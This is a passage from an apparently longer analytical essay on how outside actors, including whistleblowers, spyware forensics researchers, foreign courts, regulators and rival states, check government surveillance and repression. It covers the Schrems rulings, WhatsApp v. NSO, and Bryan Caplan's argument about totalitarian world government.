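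Snowden could not return to the United States, where he faced charges under the Espionage Act. Russia gave him asylum, although its government is hostile to whistleblowers.

In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An official oversight board had already reported that it had found no counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference. Britain put many of the exposed powers into a new law in 2016, with more oversight, and courts in several places later ruled against parts of the surveillance Snowden had revealed. But an outside witness can't always expose only the abuses, and Snowden's critics have a serious complaint on this point. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy and that the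 leak had badly damaged national security.

### How analysts find spyware on a phone

Spyware gives its victims little sign that it is there. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He suspected a trap and forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its analysts opened the link on their own phone and watched it install spyware, which they traced to the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO's product, Pegasus, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. The attack relied on three previously unknown flaws in Apple's software, which Apple fixed for all its customers about two weeks later.

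Mansoor, who supplied the evidence, was the one without foreign protection. Emirati police arrested him the following March, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The Pegasus Project of July 2021 began with a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit organisation in Paris, and Amnesty International had obtained the list and believed that NSO's customers had selected the numbers because their owners were of interest. More than 80 journalists in ten countries identified some of the owners. Amnesty's technicians then examined 67 phones for the names of known Pegasus processes and for connections to servers that the spyware used. They found signs of a successful infection on 23 and of an attempt on 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

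NSO denied that the list was connected to its customers' targets and said it sold only to vetted governments, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. Its denial has some force against the list, because a phone number there proves at most that somebody was interested in the owner. The denial is much weaker against Amnesty's findings on the 37 phones, because Citizen Lab repeated the analysis on copies of several of them and agreed. Amnesty also released its software so that others could run the same tests.

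Researchers who do this work have been targeted themselves. Around the end of 2018, men using false identities arranged meetings with two Citizen Lab researchers and tried to get them to say something discreditable about their work. One researcher brought journalists to the lunch meeting. In Canada and the United States, the worst outcome for the researchers was an embarrassing conversation. The spyware company NSO later faced American sanctions and lawsuits, which would have been hard to bring without forensic evidence collected by someone outside the governments that were its customers.

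### Does exposure reduce abuse?

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied how governments in 145 countries behaved after the United Nations, Amnesty International or the Western press publicly criticised them between 1975 and 2000. Criticised governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding better elections. Most did not stop killing and torturing people, and some did more of it. Hafner-Burton suggested that some rulers couldn't control their own security forces, while others used terror to offset the reforms they had made.

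Later results are more hopeful under certain conditions. Amanda Murdie and David Davis's *Shaming and Blaming* (2012) used data on more than 400 human rights organisations and found that criticism was associated with better behaviour when the organisations were also present in the country or when other governments and groups joined in. Matthew Krain's *J'accuse!* (2012) found that exposure reduced the severity of genocides and political mass killings already under way. Both findings fit the Xinjiang record reasonably well. Beijing let almost no independent organisation work in the region, and it had enough supporters at the United Nations to win a vote.

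Exposure can also backfire. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that governments mostly condemn their rivals, who have the least reason to listen and can present the criticism at home as an attack on the nation. A friendly government would have more influence, but it has more to lose by speaking. In an earlier study of the UN's periodic reviews of each country's human rights record, Terman and Erik Voeten found that states were easier on their strategic partners and more likely to accept criticism from them. Much of the criticism of China over Xinjiang came from the United States, a rival.

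Some scholars suspect that a government under pressure over one abuse switches to another that foreigners can't see as easily. Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons re-examined two prominent findings of such switching in 2021 and judged the evidence weak.

In all these studies, criticism and abuse will appear together even if criticism helps, because the worst governments attract the most criticism. The measures of abuse also come largely from reports by the organisations doing the criticising, so a country's score can get worse when they look harder at it, even if abuse there has not increased.

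The data are also mostly about killing, torture and elections, not surveillance. They compare governments that got more criticism with governments that got less, but any of these governments might have been found out. The data also omit abuses that the risk of exposure prevented, such as a camp that a ruler decided not to build because satellites would see it. The studies therefore give fairly good reason to doubt that exposure stops a determined government, but provide very little evidence about what governments would do if exposure were impossible.

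### Who pays the outside witnesses

A witness beyond one government's reach may depend heavily on another government. Congress funds Radio Free Asia through the US Agency for Global Media. In 2025 Kari Lake, whom President Trump had appointed to run the agency, terminated the grants, alleging waste and anti-Trump bias, according to CNA's *Radio Free Asia says it resumes broadcasts to China*. By October the broadcaster had laid off or furloughed over 90 per cent of its staff, according to Tibetan Review's *Radio Free Asia, including Tibetan service, resumes broadcasting* (2026), and it stopped producing news. Lake's cuts did more damage to the broadcaster in a few months than China had done in years of jamming its signal and arresting its reporters' relatives. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run *Global Times*, had greeted the cuts as "such great news".

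Congress then voted $653 million for the agency for 2026, down from $867 million in each of the two previous years but far more than the $153 million Trump had requested to shut it down. Korean and Burmese broadcasts had resumed in December 2025, and Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur broadcasts followed in February, with the Mandarin audio online only.

Lake complained that Radio Free Asia had transmitted almost nothing for a year despite receiving nearly $60 million. She also said, according to Infostart's *Ami most újraindult, az Pekingnek és Phenjannak biztos nem tetszik* (2026), that it should report honestly and effectively, in line with American national interests. Honest reporting can conflict with those interests. The broadcaster's supporters sometimes also justify its work by its value to the United States. The International Campaign for Tibet's *Unsilenced Voice* defends Tibetan-language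 services as "vital instruments of U.S. foreign policy". That phrase is useful to the Chinese embassy, which accuses Radio Free Asia of smearing China.

Zenz's tenders, the satellite images and the app all support the same conclusion, so the funding doesn't make the Xinjiang reporting false. But it does affect which countries get attention and for how long. It also extends beyond radio. The Open Technology Fund, which depends on the US Agency for Global Media, supported the satellite investigation in BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020). Private funding isn't necessarily steadier. BuzzFeed closed its news division in 2023, two years after the investigation won a Pulitzer Prize.

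Having several possible funders is probably the best protection. When the same cuts hit Radio Free Europe, the European Union gave it 5.5 million euros in emergency funding.

In September 2026, on the thirtieth anniversary of its first broadcast, Radio Free Asia (2026) said it was rebuilding from the ground up. It had kept its language teams working on contract for a year and was paying for limited shortwave broadcasts itself, because it still had no access to the US government's transmitters and satellites. It plans to hire permanent staff and base half its workforce overseas, closer to its sources, which may also put more staff within reach of the governments they cover. It was still reporting on Uyghur prisoners in October, but it is rebuilding its Korean and Mandarin desks before its Uyghur desk.

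## Foreign courts and regulators as checks on surveillance

A judge in Luxembourg can't make the US National Security Agency stop reading someone's email, because she can't enforce an order in Maryland and has no say over the agency's budget. But European courts and regulators have a good deal of power over the companies that carry the email, because those companies want customers in Europe.

Regulators can fine a company for exposing its users to a foreign state. According to Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, largely because staff in China had remote access to European users' data, and the Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026. Courts can also award damages, though individuals have won only small sums so far. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a German man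 because one of its websites had passed his internet address to Meta in the United States. Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, thinks the case could lead to large class actions. If three million users each received €400, the total would be €1.2 billion.

Governments can stop domestic firms from supplying a foreign spyware maker. A court can block all transfers of personal data to a country, which hurts thousands of companies and gives them a reason to lobby for better privacy law there.

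After a defeat of this kind, an agency may collect less data or delete it sooner. Or it may continue collecting as before under a new statute, with a new office to hear complaints. The office has some value to people who complain, but campaigners who win one sometimes talk as though the surveillance had ended.

### The Schrems cases

EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country that doesn't protect it. The European Commission can permit transfers to a country by deciding that its protection is "adequate", which the EU Court of Justice takes to mean "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. In 2000 the Commission made such a decision for American companies that signed up to the Safe Harbour privacy principles.

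In June 2013, within weeks of Snowden's first disclosures, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained about Facebook to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Facebook had its European headquarters. He argued that American law did not protect his data from the National Security Agency once Facebook had sent it to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had already decided that the Safe Harbour scheme adequately protected data sent there. Schrems took the regulator to the Irish High Court, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether a regulator could investigate such a complaint despite the Commission's decision.

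In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national data protection regulator could investigate a complaint about data transfers to the United States, even though the European Commission's Safe Harbour decision had approved such transfers. The court then struck down that decision. It had no jurisdiction over American intelligence agencies, but it could review whether the Commission had properly checked American law, and it found that the Commission had not. It added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that people must have some way to challenge such access in court.

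The United States and the European Commission replaced Safe Harbour with the Privacy Shield in 2016. By then President Obama had ordered the intelligence agencies to extend to foreigners some of their rules for Americans' data, such as limits on how long they keep it. The Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the State Department to take complaints from Europeans. Schrems meanwhile rewrote his complaint, because Facebook was now relying on standard contracts approved by the Commission.

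The Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield too, in July 2020. The court's main concern was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies compel companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The judges found that the programme wasn't limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the Privacy Shield's ombudsperson was part of the executive and couldn't bind the agencies. They left the standard contracts in place, but told companies and regulators to stop transfers wherever a contract couldn't protect the data.

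President Biden's answer was an executive order in October 2022. It tells the agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate to one of twelve listed objectives, and forbids spying to suppress dissent. The president can add objectives, in secret if publishing them would endanger national security. The order also set up a way to complain:

1. A European complains to her national data regulator. She doesn't have to show that anyone spied on her.
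2. The regulator passes the complaint to a civil liberties official in the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, who investigates.
3. If she is unhappy with the result, she can go to a new Data Protection Review Court, where a special advocate argues her side in the classified proceedings. The court can order an agency to delete data.
4. She gets a standard reply, which doesn't tell her whether anyone had watched her.

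The Commission accepted these arrangements in July 2023 and adopted the current deal, the Data Privacy Framework. That May, the Irish regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion and given it about five months to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. The new deal took effect before the deadline and allowed Meta to continue the transfers.

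Schrems won twice at Europe's highest court, which found fault with the American programme both times, but his data never stopped going to America. The legal form of American surveillance changed a lot, and foreigners can now complain to a body that wasn't available to them in 2013. Changes in what the agencies collect are much harder to find. Their annual statistics list about 89,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2013 and 292,000 in 2024. The rulings had no obvious effect on these figures, though some of the growth may come from more people communicating online, and it might have been larger without the rulings.

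American critics also accuse the EU of holding the United States to a standard that its own members don't meet. They have a point, since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. This gives the Court of Justice less control over French or German intelligence than its demands on Washington might suggest.

### The Data Privacy Framework since 2023

The current deal, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has survived its first challenge. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, argued that the Data Protection Review Court wasn't independent and that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the attorney general could remove the review court's judges only for cause, and that judicial review after the fact was enough for bulk collection. Latombe appealed that October, and the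 Court of Justice had still not ruled in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, before President Trump fired Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The board had earlier found the bulk collection of phone records to be of little use, and the Commission had counted on it to check that the new complaints system worked. The firings and a planned departure left one member, a Republican, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the board could no longer open or close projects. A judge ruled the firings illegal in May 2025, but an appeals court order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) kept the members out while the government appealed.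 Their lawyer was still arguing the case in November 2026, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

The board's staff kept working, and their report on Section 702 came out in April 2026. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that favours renewing the programme, highlights some encouraging figures from the report. For instance, FBI searches for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. This is a real change in practice, which Congress and American judges had pressed for, but it benefits Americans and does nothing for foreigners abroad.

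In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. That agency enforces companies' promises under the Data Privacy Framework, and the European Commission's decision approving the framework describes the agency as independent. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the agency in that decision and calls on the European Commission to withdraw it. The EU's data protection board asked the European Commission for a review in July.

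The headline was premature, since more than 3,700 organisations were still taking part in the framework in November, according to US Commerce Department figures that Duball reports. A Commission official also told a privacy conference that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. She is right that the Federal Trade Commission polices companies and has never supervised spies. On surveillance, noyb's less dramatic complaint is stronger. The Data Protection Review Court sits inside the Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order Trump could rewrite at any time. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but had not lodged it by November.

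Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme a year at a time, and that an approval remains valid after the statute lapses. The court last approved it in March, so companies must keep handing over data until March 2027 or face fines of $250,000 a day. In November, supporters of the programme were trying to renew the law through the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026).

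The government should have published the March ruling by 13 September but hadn't done so when a Washington privacy group sued for it on 24 November. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, quotes a senator's statement that the judges had "found major compliance problems". This is hard to reconcile with the favourable figures in the staff report, and outsiders can't tell which account is right until they see the ruling. European judges have the same difficulty, because they have to assess American safeguards largely from what the American government chooses to release.

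### WhatsApp v. NSO

Suing a private spyware company should be easier than suing an intelligence agency. WhatsApp sued the spyware company NSO in California in 2019 after finding that NSO's Pegasus software had gone through WhatsApp's servers to reach about 1,400 users. NSO first argued that it shared the immunity of its government customers. An appeals court rejected this in 2021 because NSO is a private company, not a state, and the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023.

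NSO then resisted handing over the Pegasus source code. It offered to show part of the code, but only to an Israeli citizen in Israel, so the California court could make little use of it. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton sanctioned NSO for this and found it liable for hacking and breach of contract. Evidence in the case showed that NSO had built another way into phones through WhatsApp and continued to use it after WhatsApp sued.

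In May 2025 a jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, because she thought the jury's figure excessive. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The injunction was much more important than the damages, because a company with government customers can afford $4 million, but NSO had warned that the injunction might put it out of business (Singh, 2026, *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*).

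NSO is still in business and has appealed against the injunction. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta claimed in *Fighting Spyware* (2026) that it had disrupted new attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links and had removed test accounts created by NSO. Hamilton refused WhatsApp's request in October. WhatsApp's evidence came from a Meta engineer, who said 23 new accounts bore the marks of earlier NSO testing but would not explain in detail how he knew. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she found this evidence less than "clear and convincing".

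Meta had withheld the details because they would show NSO and every other spyware maker how to avoid detection. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason. Judge Hamilton could hardly punish NSO on Meta's word alone, but a plaintiff who gives her the proof she wants may make the next attack harder to detect. Courts can let lawyers see confidential evidence without publishing it, which would probably solve the problem, but Meta would have to trust NSO's lawyers.

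The US Commerce Department had already put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, so American firms need a licence to sell it technology. NSO has lobbied to get off the list, and American investors bought control of the company in 2025, which may help its case in Washington. It was still listed in June 2026, when Meta urged the government to leave the restrictions in place.

NSO's business has suffered, and one of its routes into people's phones is now riskier to use, but the practical change is modest. NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for other ways into phones, including through browsers and operating systems. A government that can't get Pegasus, NSO's spyware, can also buy from a competitor.

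### Exiles who sue governments in Britain

Governments that buy spyware have a better defence than the companies that sell it, because one country's courts normally refuse to judge another state. Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978 follows this rule but makes an exception for personal injury caused by an act in the United Kingdom. Two groups of exiles have argued that the exception covers spyware.

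Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist with asylum in Britain, sued Saudi Arabia for infecting his iPhones with Pegasus spyware in 2018. Saudi Arabia's lawyers argued that the personal-injury exception to state immunity didn't cover acts of state, and that anyone who hacked him would have done it from abroad. The High Court rejected both arguments in August 2022, holding that the exception applied because the spyware had operated on phones in London. The Court of Appeal dismissed Saudi Arabia's appeal after it failed to provide security for costs, and in January 2026 the High Court awarded Al-Masarir more than £3 million.

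Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini dissidents in London, accused Bahrain of infecting their laptops in 2011 with the spyware FinSpy. The High Court allowed the case to continue in 2023. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed that remotely hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, and that psychiatric harm counts as personal injury. Bahrain sought a further appeal to the Supreme Court, whose decision would be final.

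An exile in the United States would probably have lost. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland whose computer was also infected with FinSpy. American law has a similar exception, but the judges held that it applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia's agents had planned the hacking abroad. A victim of the same spyware can therefore win damages in a London court but not in an American one.

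A claimant who wins in London may still not collect damages, because British law protects a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commerce. Al-Masarir can't seize the Saudi embassy, for example. No court has ordered Saudi Arabia or Bahrain to stop spying on anyone, and there is no good evidence that either has stopped. The cases have changed the legal risk of hacking an exile in Britain, but they don't help a critic in Riyadh. The exception to state immunity doesn't cover the hacking of her phone there, and the government she would be suing controls the courts.

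### Foreigners' rights against the country that spies on them

Most democracies protect their own residents from surveillance far better than they protect everybody else. Judges in two European courts have narrowed the gap.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used to assume that the constitution didn't protect foreigners abroad. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged this, and in May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that German officials must respect the privacy of communications and the freedom of the press wherever they act. The court did not ban bulk interception of foreign traffic, but it gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write a law with proper limits, independent supervision and special protection for people such as journalists and lawyers.

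The resulting law set up a control council of senior judges who must approve the main surveillance measures beforehand. That probably affects practice, since the BND now has to justify itself to people who can refuse. But the law also caps interception at 30 per cent of the capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks, and the BND seems very unlikely ever to get near that limit.

*Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023) raised the same question at the European Court of Human Rights. Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, a security researcher living in Berlin, suspected that GCHQ had intercepted their communications. The British tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies had told them that Britain owed them no duty under the European Convention on Human Rights because they weren't in Britain.

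The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain was responsible for GCHQ's searching and reading of messages in Britain, wherever the sender was. It reasoned that when police search a house while its owner is abroad, the invasion of privacy still happens at the house. The court found a violation of the right to privacy.

By then Parliament had replaced the law in question. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court had also accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has adequate safeguards, including independent approval from the start. GCHQ therefore continued intercepting communications after losing the case. Wieder and Guarnieri did win people abroad the right to have their complaints heard.

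Rulings like these depend on judges who are willing to protect people with no vote in the country that watches them, and on a government that obeys the judges. They don't require leverage over a foreign power. In principle a world authority's own courts could do the same, so the German case is encouraging for the hope that a single global regime could restrain itself. The British case is less encouraging, because Britain's own tribunal had turned the two men away and it took a court outside Britain to find in their favour.

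### Apple's encrypted backups

Governments also check one another directly. In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to iCloud backups that users had protected with an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection. Apple doesn't hold the keys to these backups, so it would have had to weaken the encryption to comply. The order reportedly applied to users worldwide. British law prohibits a company from disclosing that it has received such an order, but *The Washington Post* reported this one in February.

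Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain. It also appealed to the tribunal that had turned away Wieder and Guarnieri, and in April the judges refused the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

British ministers had more to fear from Washington. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress urged the new director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, to reconsider intelligence sharing with Britain unless Britain withdrew the order. Trump likened the order to something you would hear about in China. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

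The following month, according to press reports, the Home Office issued a new order covering only British users. American pressure had therefore changed who the demand covered but not what it required. Americans kept their encrypted backups, while British users still couldn't turn the feature on. Gabbard had no particular duty to British users, and the US government, which collects foreigners' messages under Section 702, can't easily claim to be defending privacy for its own sake. It was protecting its citizens and one of its largest companies. A foreign government with these motives can be a useful check on surveillance, but only for the people it cares about.

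### How allied agencies get round the limits

If a country forbids its intelligence agency to spy on its own citizens without a warrant, an allied agency might treat those citizens as ordinary foreigners, collect their messages under its own looser rules, and pass them back. Neither agency would have broken the law that governs it. The Five Eyes countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could easily do this, since they have shared intercepts since soon after the Second World War.

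American rules forbid asking a foreign partner to do what would be illegal at home, and the agencies deny that they do this on purpose, but something close to it has happened. In 2013 a Canadian judge, Richard Mosley, discovered that Canada's security service had obtained warrants from his court to monitor Canadians abroad and had then asked allied agencies to help, without telling him. He ruled that the service had misled the court. In response, Parliament passed a law in 2015 that allows judges to authorise surveillance abroad regardless of the foreign country's law. After that, the service had to be more honest with its judges, but it also had clearer permission for the surveillance it had already been doing.

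A British case ended in a similar way. In February 2015 the intelligence tribunal ruled that GCHQ's access to material from the American programmes had been unlawful because the rules for handling it were secret. This was the tribunal's first ruling against the agencies. But the government had disclosed a summary of the rules during the case, and the tribunal held that this made the access lawful from then on, so GCHQ could keep receiving the material. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reviewed the arrangement and found no violation, by 12 votes to 5.

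German judges took the danger more seriously. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the BND had for years run search terms supplied by the National Security Agency through its own intercepts. In 2015 it emerged that many of these terms targeted European companies and governments. The 2020 ruling therefore requires the BND to check a partner's search terms and to examine the results before sharing them. This closes part of the gap, provided the BND actually carries out these checks.

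If the Five Eyes agencies share intelligence freely, a person may be able to appeal to courts in five countries and still face what is effectively one surveillance system. This is a strong objection to counting every independent court as a separate safeguard, but it is weaker against courts outside the alliance. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg could rule on the American and British programmes partly because neither court answered solely to a Five Eyes government.

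### Whose rulings other governments notice

Even a fearless court can check another country's surveillance only if its own jurisdiction has something that country or its companies want. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) quotes an American official who stresses how much of the transatlantic economy depends on moving data. If Uruguay's supreme court had ruled for Schrems, Facebook could have left Uruguay, and no US president would have signed an executive order in response.

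Foreign leverage also depends on the kind of state under pressure. American officials negotiated with Brussels because American companies demanded it and had political influence. China's police face much less pressure from companies. In October 2019 the United States placed Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, and other suppliers of surveillance in Xinjiang on the Entity List. The police in Xinjiang kept their cameras. Hikvision, whose most important customers were in China, found substitutes for American parts, and its revenue was higher in 2024 than in 2019.

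## Rival states and competitive pressure

A rival state can pressure a single supplier, such as a camera maker, by blacklisting it. It can also pressure the regime itself by defeating it in war, overtaking it in wealth and science, showing its people a freer life, or helping its opponents.

A stronger enemy can defeat a repressive regime even if that enemy is no freer. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years before communist Vietnam's army drove them from power in January 1979. Economic and scientific losses matter mainly to rulers who fear a richer neighbour or can no longer pay their police.

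People can see an example of a freer life only if a freer country exists and they have some way of observing it, and seeing it does not always turn them against their own government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys of young East Germans from the late 1980s and found that those who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their lives and with the regime. This was probably because they watched mostly for entertainment, which made life in East Germany easier to bear.

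Aid to opponents has a mixed record too. In the 1980s the United States secretly sent money and printing equipment to Solidarity, the banned Polish trade union, which won a partly free election in 1989. The help kept underground newspapers going, but Poland's debts and Moscow's refusal to send troops probably mattered more to the outcome. A foreign power may also aid the government doing the surveillance instead of its opponents. The United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and later helped to build the shah's secret police.

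### Caplan's argument about successors

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument that tyranny depends on having no freer rivals, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). By "totalitarian" he means a regime that tries to remake human nature, turning ordinary selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. In outline, and drawing on his earlier summary for Econlib (2005), the argument is:

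1. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and new leaders softened the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao.
2. The new leaders softened them partly because they knew that people in freer countries lived better.
3. A regime could prevent this by isolating its future leaders from outside influences.
4. A regime that did so would fall dangerously behind its rivals.
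5. So a totalitarian regime with freer rivals has to risk either leaders who lose faith or growing weakness.

A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, so Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008).

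His argument requires rival states that differ from one another, not just several of them. On the Utilitarian Podcast he pointed out that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has three superpowers instead of a world state. All three are closed off and none is freer than the others, so their people have nothing better to compare their lives with.

### Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

Nazi Germany fits the first premise but is little evidence for the rest. No successor to Hitler had time to soften the regime. Stalin's Soviet Union, itself totalitarian, did most of the fighting on land against Germany. The Allies fought Germany because it attacked its neighbours, not because of how it treated Germans. Franco's dictatorship in Spain stayed out of the war and lasted until he died in 1975. Rival armies are therefore a poor safeguard against a regime that oppresses only its own people, and even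 in Germany's case they arrived too late to save about six million Jews.

The Soviet Union eased its repression twice, for different reasons. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months, and in 1956 Khrushchev denounced him. The country was not falling behind the West economically at the time. Popov (2014), in *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s*, counts it with Japan as one of only two major developing countries that narrowed the gap with the West between the 1920s and the 1960s. Stalin's successors had all lived in fear that he would have them shot, which is a more obvious motive for the change than envy of the West.

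By the 1980s the Soviet Union was losing. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, assembled evidence of how badly:

- Soviet growth rates halved between 1975 and 1980.
- Over the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Before the First World War a gap of 0.8 points with Germany had been enough to alarm Britain's politicians.
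- The Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of the size of the American one in 1970, according to CIA estimates that many economists think too generous.
- The number of foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11 per cent between 1981 and 1985, although the country was spending a growing share of its income on research.

Brooks and Wohlforth think this decline explains much of why Soviet leaders gave up the Cold War, including why new ideas appealed to them. Other scholars give the ideas a larger independent role. They argue that the decline was still fairly mild in the mid-1980s and that a different leader could have responded differently. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the slowdown had lasted too long to be a passing slump, and that the Soviet Union, unlike Britain before 1914, had a single rival to measure every loss against.

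Even if they are right, they explain only a change in foreign policy. A leader who wanted to save money could have withdrawn from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and still used the secret police as much as before. Caplan (2010), who wrote of Gorbachev's generation that "as tyrants go, they were wimps", himself thinks a more ruthless man would have stayed in power.

If so, Caplan has to explain where the wimps came from, and his later answer weakens his earlier argument. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he says that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, but stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who eventually outnumber them. A reader added that the first dictator removes everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so his successor is bound to be milder. Neither process requires a foreign rival. The blog Abandoned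 Footnotes describes a similar pattern across communist dictatorships. After a radical phase, there is often a duller one in which leaders protect their privileges and hand out more material benefits.

A totalitarian world government might therefore soften after a generation or two, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s. Fewer people would be executed, but surveillance might not fall much. Abandoned Footnotes lists Erich Honecker of East Germany among the milder successors, but the full-time staff of his secret police, the Stasi, roughly doubled to 91,000 between 1971, when he took over, and 1989.

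### China and North Korea

China after Mao is the best case for the second premise. In the autumn of 1978 Deng Xiaoping visited Japan, where he rode the bullet train, and Singapore, whose mostly Chinese population had become far richer than China's. He began his reforms that winter. Events within China also influenced the reforms. Around the same time, farmers in Anhui province were secretly dividing up their collective's land because they were hungry. Caplan also suspects that Deng had lost his faith in revolution when Mao's Red Guards crippled his son. But Deng seems to have learned from abroad how far behind China was and what it might do about it.

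Later events fit the argument much less well, because rulers can evidently learn from exposure to freer countries how to get rich and stay in power. By the government's count, more than six million Chinese went abroad to study between 1978 and 2019. China became the world's second-largest economy, and its police built the surveillance system in Xinjiang. Its leaders had studied the Soviet collapse closely and concluded that they should not loosen political control.

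Caplan could reply that China stopped being totalitarian in his sense when it stopped trying to remake everybody. That is a fair description of most of the country, though the re-education camps make it hard to apply to Xinjiang. But this reply limits his argument, because freer rivals may help end attempts to remake people without ending mass surveillance.

North Korea accepted isolation, and its economy fell far behind South Korea's. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on competition and the long-term future, puts it at about a twentieth the size of the South's, and the Bank of Korea's estimates are nearer a sixtieth. The Kim family has still ruled since 1948. The country has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul, so no rival is likely to invade, and China supplies most of its trade. The regime plainly still fears the example of a freer life, since a 2020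 law allows up to 15 years of forced labour for watching South Korean programmes and death for distributing them in quantity.

Caplan told the podcast that North Korea's nuclear arsenal might make the dictatorship almost immortal, and gave Kim Jong Un an 80 per cent chance of ruling until he died. Kim also fits the second premise poorly, because he saw a rich democracy up close when he went to school in Switzerland, yet had his uncle executed two years after taking power.

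The fourth premise therefore needs a qualification, because falling behind is dangerous only if a rival might exploit it or the ruler minds. Soviet leaders wanted their country to remain a superpower, so they could not stop competing with the United States. The Kims wanted only to survive, which they could do even if North Korea stayed poor.

### Europe's many rulers

Historians make a more hopeful case for rivalry, based on early modern Europe. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's political division contributed to its scientific and industrial advances. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory, where a famous scholar might be welcome. A printer in one city could publish what the censors of another had banned. Because educated Europeans shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, a book printed in Holland could find readers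 in Italy. Rulers who knew this had less to gain from suppressing an idea. Mokyr therefore thinks Europe needed both political division and a common intellectual life to make these advances.

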